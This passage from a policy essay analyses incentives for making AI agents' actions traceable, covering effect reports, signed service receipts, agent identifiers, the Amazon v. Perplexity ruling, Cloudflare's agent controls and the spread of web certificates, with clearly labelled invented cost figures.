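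These invented yearly figures illustrate the condition for a large retailer. Better records save it $30,000, the equivalent of preventing 375 double refunds of $80 each. The software and staff cost $40,000. The expected loss from disclosure is $60,000, for example from a 6% chance of losing a $1 million lawsuit. The penalty for refusing is also $1 million.

| Chance of a penalty | *b + pL* | *c + d* | Does compliance pay? |
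|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $30,000 | $100,000 | No |
| 5% | $80,000 | $100,000 | No |
| 7% | $100,000 | $100,000 | It makes no difference |
| 10% | $130,000 | $100,000 | Yes |

The chance of a penalty is hard to raise because the model provider and the authorities usually can't tell when a report is missing. If they caught only 1% of refusals, the penalty would have to exceed $7 million to deter refusal. Many retailers could not pay that much, and raising a penalty beyond what a company can pay does not deter it further. Independent records from services would help more than larger fines, because an authority could compare the records with the reports it had received to find missing ones.

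The condition treats compliance as all or nothing, but the retailer could also comply badly. A report of "duplicate payment, cause unknown" might satisfy a reporting rule while costing almost nothing to produce and revealing very little.

### Which records companies already make

Sello is an extreme case of a protocol that burdens one party and benefits another. Figuera puts its adoption in 2026 at zero and says services "wouldn't" issue the receipts, because no law requires it, no customer demands it and there is no commercial pressure to do it. Zero adoption alone would mean little for a protocol at version 0.1, but the same reasons would apply to almost any receipt that a service has to sign for someone else's benefit.

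Tools that record an agent from the integrator's side have been adopted much more widely. Figuera lists five, including Langfuse and LangSmith, and describes their approach as the one companies already use in production at scale. The company that pays for such a tool also uses its records to find out why its own agent failed. Signed web requests have spread for a similar reason, since a signature can help the signer's agent get past systems that block bots.

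### Why developers might hide their agents

A signature helps an agent only if websites treat identified agents well. Anthropic told NIST that if identification makes it easier to block agents or charge them by default, developers will have a "perverse incentive" to obscure what their agents are. Honest developers would then lose business to those who hide their agents' identity. Anthropic added that foreign developers might not follow American norms of transparency, so rules that punish disclosure could put American companies at a disadvantage.

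The size of this incentive depends on how well websites can detect hidden agents. Suppose a shopping agent earns $2 for each purchase it completes and attempts 1,000 purchases (again, the figures are invented):

| What shops do | Earnings if the agent identifies itself | Earnings if it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Block 30% of identified agents and catch 5% of hidden ones | $1,400 | $1,900 |
| Block 10% of identified agents and catch 5% of hidden ones | $1,800 | $1,900 |
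| Block 10% of identified agents and catch 15% of hidden ones | $1,800 | $1,700 |

In this example, becoming more welcoming is not enough. Shops also have to get better at catching agents that pretend to be people.

Websites have good reasons to refuse some agents. Rijo describes Cloudflare's argument that websites bear the cost when a shopper disputes an agent's order, someone abuses a password, or an agent reads an article without anyone seeing the advertisements. Agents also work around the clock and in parallel, while many sites plan their capacity around human limits. These problems are more pressing because more than half of the traffic reaching sites on Cloudflare's network is automated, and AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026).

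Cloudflare sells tools for controlling agent traffic, so it has an interest in describing that traffic as a problem. But it does not recommend that websites block all agents. It argues that blocking intermediaries becomes impractical once they carry most of the traffic, though Rijo notes that it gives no date for this. In November, Cloudflare began letting customers block some agents only on pages with advertisements. A newspaper could use this to protect its articles while still letting an agent renew a reader's subscription.

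Developers argue that an agent is just a way some people now choose to use the web. A person who cannot easily use a shop's website, for example, may depend on an agent to buy from it. Anthropic, which has its own interest because it sells agents, accepts that individual website owners should decide how agents use their content. It objects to infrastructure companies deciding for them, especially if those companies collect fees without creating value for the websites.

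Both sides want agents to identify themselves and website owners to set the terms of access. They disagree mainly about the default when an owner has not set any terms. The best default for visibility would be to admit identified agents and limit unidentified ones, because this would reward developers for identifying their agents.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A US court case has tested whether a website can use hacking law against an agent that does not identify itself. Perplexity's Comet web browser includes an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use Amazon's store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to add a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

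Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Perplexity's assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

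On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes in detail:

1. The browser runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon, like any other browser.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
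3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The assistant follows them in the user's browser. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court read "whoever" as a person and held that the assistant, however advanced, is a tool. It is therefore the user, not Perplexity, who accesses Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make users criminally liable for shopping with an agent. They concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win on either hacking claim.

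The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether an agent has to identify itself. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's warning that "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The court limited its holding to the meaning of "access" on the facts before it and left open other claims, such as tort claims. It added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

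Amazon asked the court to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the refusal left the August ruling in place. The case continues because the Ninth Circuit sent it back to the district court.

EFF, a digital rights group that joined a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling and argued that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully upstarts. But the ruling may also make agents harder to trace, because it gives cautious developers a reason to choose a less visible design. Ropes & Gray advises developers that they are less likely to have problems under the CFAA if the user's device remains the point of contact with other companies' systems. An agent that works this way can look exactly like its user. An agent that runs on its developer's servers is easier to identify, but the ruling gives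 its developer less protection.

### Ways to change the incentives

With a 5% chance of a penalty, the retailer in the earlier example would be $20,000 worse off complying than not complying. Complying would become the better choice financially if its benefit rose by more than $20,000, the chance of a penalty rose above 7%, or the expected loss from disclosure fell below $40,000. Researchers, companies and lawmakers have several ways to make these changes.

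A service that agents need can admit only agents with identifiers. Because the service checks every request, it will catch almost everyone who openly refuses to use an identifier, and it doesn't have to wait for a new law. The main objection is that whoever keeps the list of approved agents can decide who gets to compete. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* points out that developers who want Cloudflare's approval must apply, meet its policies and reach a minimum volume of traffic. A new developer with few users might not reach that minimum. Services could avoid this problem by accepting any valid signature and then judging each agent by its conduct. Both approaches identify who is acting but don't show what happened afterwards.

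**Contract terms.** A model provider could require effect reports in its API terms, and websites can ban unidentified agents in theirs. Breaking such terms can have legal consequences. Ropes & Gray cite LinkedIn's case against hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's site. LinkedIn failed to stop hiQ under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but later won $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

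A model provider would find its terms much harder to enforce, because it cannot see the double refund that the retailer failed to report. Websites' terms raise a different problem. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that ordinary people could face serious legal exposure if they had to check for permission before using each website. But he accepts that website operators need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors, and he doubts there are easy answers.

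A law could offer liability relief by stopping courts from using a prompt and honest effect report as evidence against the company that sent it. This could protect careless companies and leave their victims without proof, but lawmakers could reduce that risk by protecting only the report. A customer who was charged twice could still sue and demand the payment records, but could not cite the retailer's report as an admission. Relief works poorly by itself because, without a penalty for silence, the retailer would still be $10,000 short even if disclosure cost it nothing.

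An insurer could charge less to cover an agent that keeps good logs, or refuse to cover one that keeps none. It could also inspect the logs after a claim, which could help it catch some false promises. But an insurer needs data on past losses to set the discount, and integrators do not yet report enough incidents to provide it. A retailer might also fear that the insurer would use the logs to reject its claims. That would add to the expected loss from disclosure and could cancel out the discount.

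Large customers can push vendors to keep proper records by refusing to buy agents that lack them. Anthropic reports that large enterprises and regulated industries already want security guarantees and data controls before they use agents for sensitive work, and that companies are building these features to meet the demand. This pressure works well on a software company that wants to sell an agent to a bank or a government, but it has little effect on a retailer that builds an agent for its own shop. Buyers also tend to demand records for their own use, so a bank that requires a complete log may also require that the model provider never receive it.

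Figuera suggests that a payment system for agents could pay only those services that issue receipts. A company selling weather data to agents, for example, would be paid once it had published a signed receipt for the request. Of the incentives discussed here, only this one puts strong pressure directly on services. However, it would not cover the many actions that nobody pays for individually, such as sending an email or deleting a file. It would also be much easier for the payment system to check that a receipt existed than to check that it was true.

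Payment systems for agents are arriving, but they do not yet require agents to identify themselves. In August, Cloudflare (2026) announced wallets that will let agents pay for data and content and will offer them a verifiable identity. Manic (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* that this identity is optional. Making it compulsory could increase visibility but might also drive some agents to a rival wallet.

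**Legal mandates.** A law can raise the chance and size of a penalty, and it applies to a company's competitors too. Figuera expects services would adopt Sello or something similar if the European Commission specified a receipt format for the AI Act's logging duties. Anthropic argues against mandated designs because agents vary so much and change so quickly that any technical requirement may be too narrow or too broad to work. It would rather governments support measurement and information-sharing.

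Anthropic would have to follow such rules, so its opposition is unsurprising. The argument is still sound for receipt formats that hardly anyone has tried, but it is weaker against a duty to report outcomes, because a law could require companies to report agent errors that cost customers more than a certain amount without specifying how to log a tool call.

For effect reports, the most promising combination is a narrow legal duty with liability relief for those who follow it. Companies that don't report would risk a penalty, while those that do would expect to lose less from disclosure. Suppose the duty kept the chance of a penalty at 5% and the relief halved the retailer's expected loss from disclosure to $30,000. Compliance would then leave the retailer $10,000 better off. For identifiers, access conditions are probably enough, provided websites use them to admit agents as well as block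 them.

### Would integrators switch to downloadable models?

A model provider that demands too much may lose the customer to a downloadable model, and with the customer the little visibility it had.

The retailer would compare the net cost of reporting with the cost of switching to a model it runs itself. In the earlier example, complying costs the retailer $100,000 and brings back $30,000, for a net cost of $70,000 a year. If running a downloadable model would cost only $50,000 more than using the API, including any loss of quality, the retailer would prefer to switch. If it would cost $200,000 more, the provider could require reporting without losing the retailer to a downloadable model, though the retailer might still move to another provider.

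Some evidence from 2026 suggests that companies would switch. Forlini reported growing interest in open models, and Willing reported that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule discouraged some firms from using the models it covered. Neither shows how many companies would switch because of effect reports. But the retention rule covered only data that customers were already sending, so a demand for new data about effects would probably meet at least as much resistance.

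Switching to an open model does not always remove the model provider. Many companies that choose an open model pay a cloud provider to run it, and the cloud provider then receives the tool calls. However, it may know less about the model than the developer that trained it, and may be unable to fix faults it finds.

Rules that apply to actions are harder to escape than rules that apply to models. A payment service can require an identifier from every agent, whichever model it uses, and the law can require every retailer to report lost money. A retailer cannot avoid either requirement by downloading a model. This is a strong reason to put requirements on integrators and services instead of relying on model providers' terms.

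### Too many formats

A service that wants to issue receipts also has to decide which kind. Figuera compares eight formats, which differ in who signs:

| Signer | Formats |
|---|---|
| The agent or the platform that runs it | Agent Receipts, Agent Passport System |
| A separate program or gateway that the integrator usually controls | Pipelock, Acta, AgentROA, Attested Intelligence |
| The agent's side and the tool's server | Signet |
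| The service | Sello |

Figuera credits only Sello with all four properties that the comparison tests, which is unsurprising because Figuera designed Sello around them. The comparison may also underrate Signet. Figuera gives Signet no credit for signing by the service, but also says that the tool's server signs responses with its own key.

If supporting one format cost a payment service $15,000 a year, supporting four would cost $60,000. The service could support only one, but it would have to pay again if its customers settled on another. Waiting is cheapest for each service, but if they all wait, no format becomes the standard. Services may also face legal costs, because the company behind Attested Intelligence has applied for a US patent on its design. Figuera argues that Sello does not infringe the patent's claims, but a cautious service would want its own lawyers to check.

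Software can translate between receipt formats only where they record the same information. A gateway's receipt for permission to make an $80 refund, for example, lacks the information that a payment service's receipt would contain. But the formats could share a way to sign, store and check their different statements. An IETF working group called SCITT is developing one for supply chains. As of May 2026, none of the group's drafts applied it to agents' tool calls, though Sello uses the same signing format and AgentROA's receipts are meant for compatible logs.

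Identifiers could develop the same problem. In November, Cloudflare announced a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation to develop standards for showing which agent is acting and for whom. Rijo reports that the coalition plans to take its work to the IETF, where Web Bot Auth is already in progress, but that Cloudflare has not named the members. The coalition could settle on one standard quickly if it includes the main agent developers and large websites, but without them it could just add another standard.

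### Why web certificates spread

The web went through a similar change. A website's certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the right site before encrypting the connection. Many site owners once had to buy certificates, install them by hand and remember to renew them. In late 2015, a nonprofit project called Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates. According to the project, the share of web pages that browsers loaded over encrypted connections rose from 58% in June 2017 to 81% in February 2020.

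Automation made the certificates cheap because no person has to review each request. Software on the website's server requests a certificate, publishes a value Let's Encrypt chose to prove that it controls the site's address, and then installs and renews the certificate. In early 2020, Let's Encrypt served about 192 million websites on a yearly budget of about $3.35 million, or less than two cents per website.

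Certificates spread partly because of their low price, but also because hosting companies could turn them on for thousands of customers at once and all the major browsers accepted the same format. Browsers also penalised sites without certificates. From July 2018, Google's Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "not secure". The penalty was small, but Chrome applied it automatically every time someone opened such a page. In terms of the condition, the cost was close to zero and the chance of a penalty was close to 100%.

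Much of this could also work for agent records. The companies that write popular agent frameworks could pass on call IDs by default, and a large payment processor could issue receipts for all its merchants without the merchants writing any code. But so far no software fills the browser's role by refusing, or at least warning, when a receipt is missing.

The expected loss from disclosure would also remain. An effect report describes a mistake that the retailer might have to pay for, whereas a certificate reveals almost nothing about how a website's owner behaves. Identifiers are closer to certificates, because they show who sent a request without revealing whether anything went wrong. They are therefore likely to spread well before effect reports.
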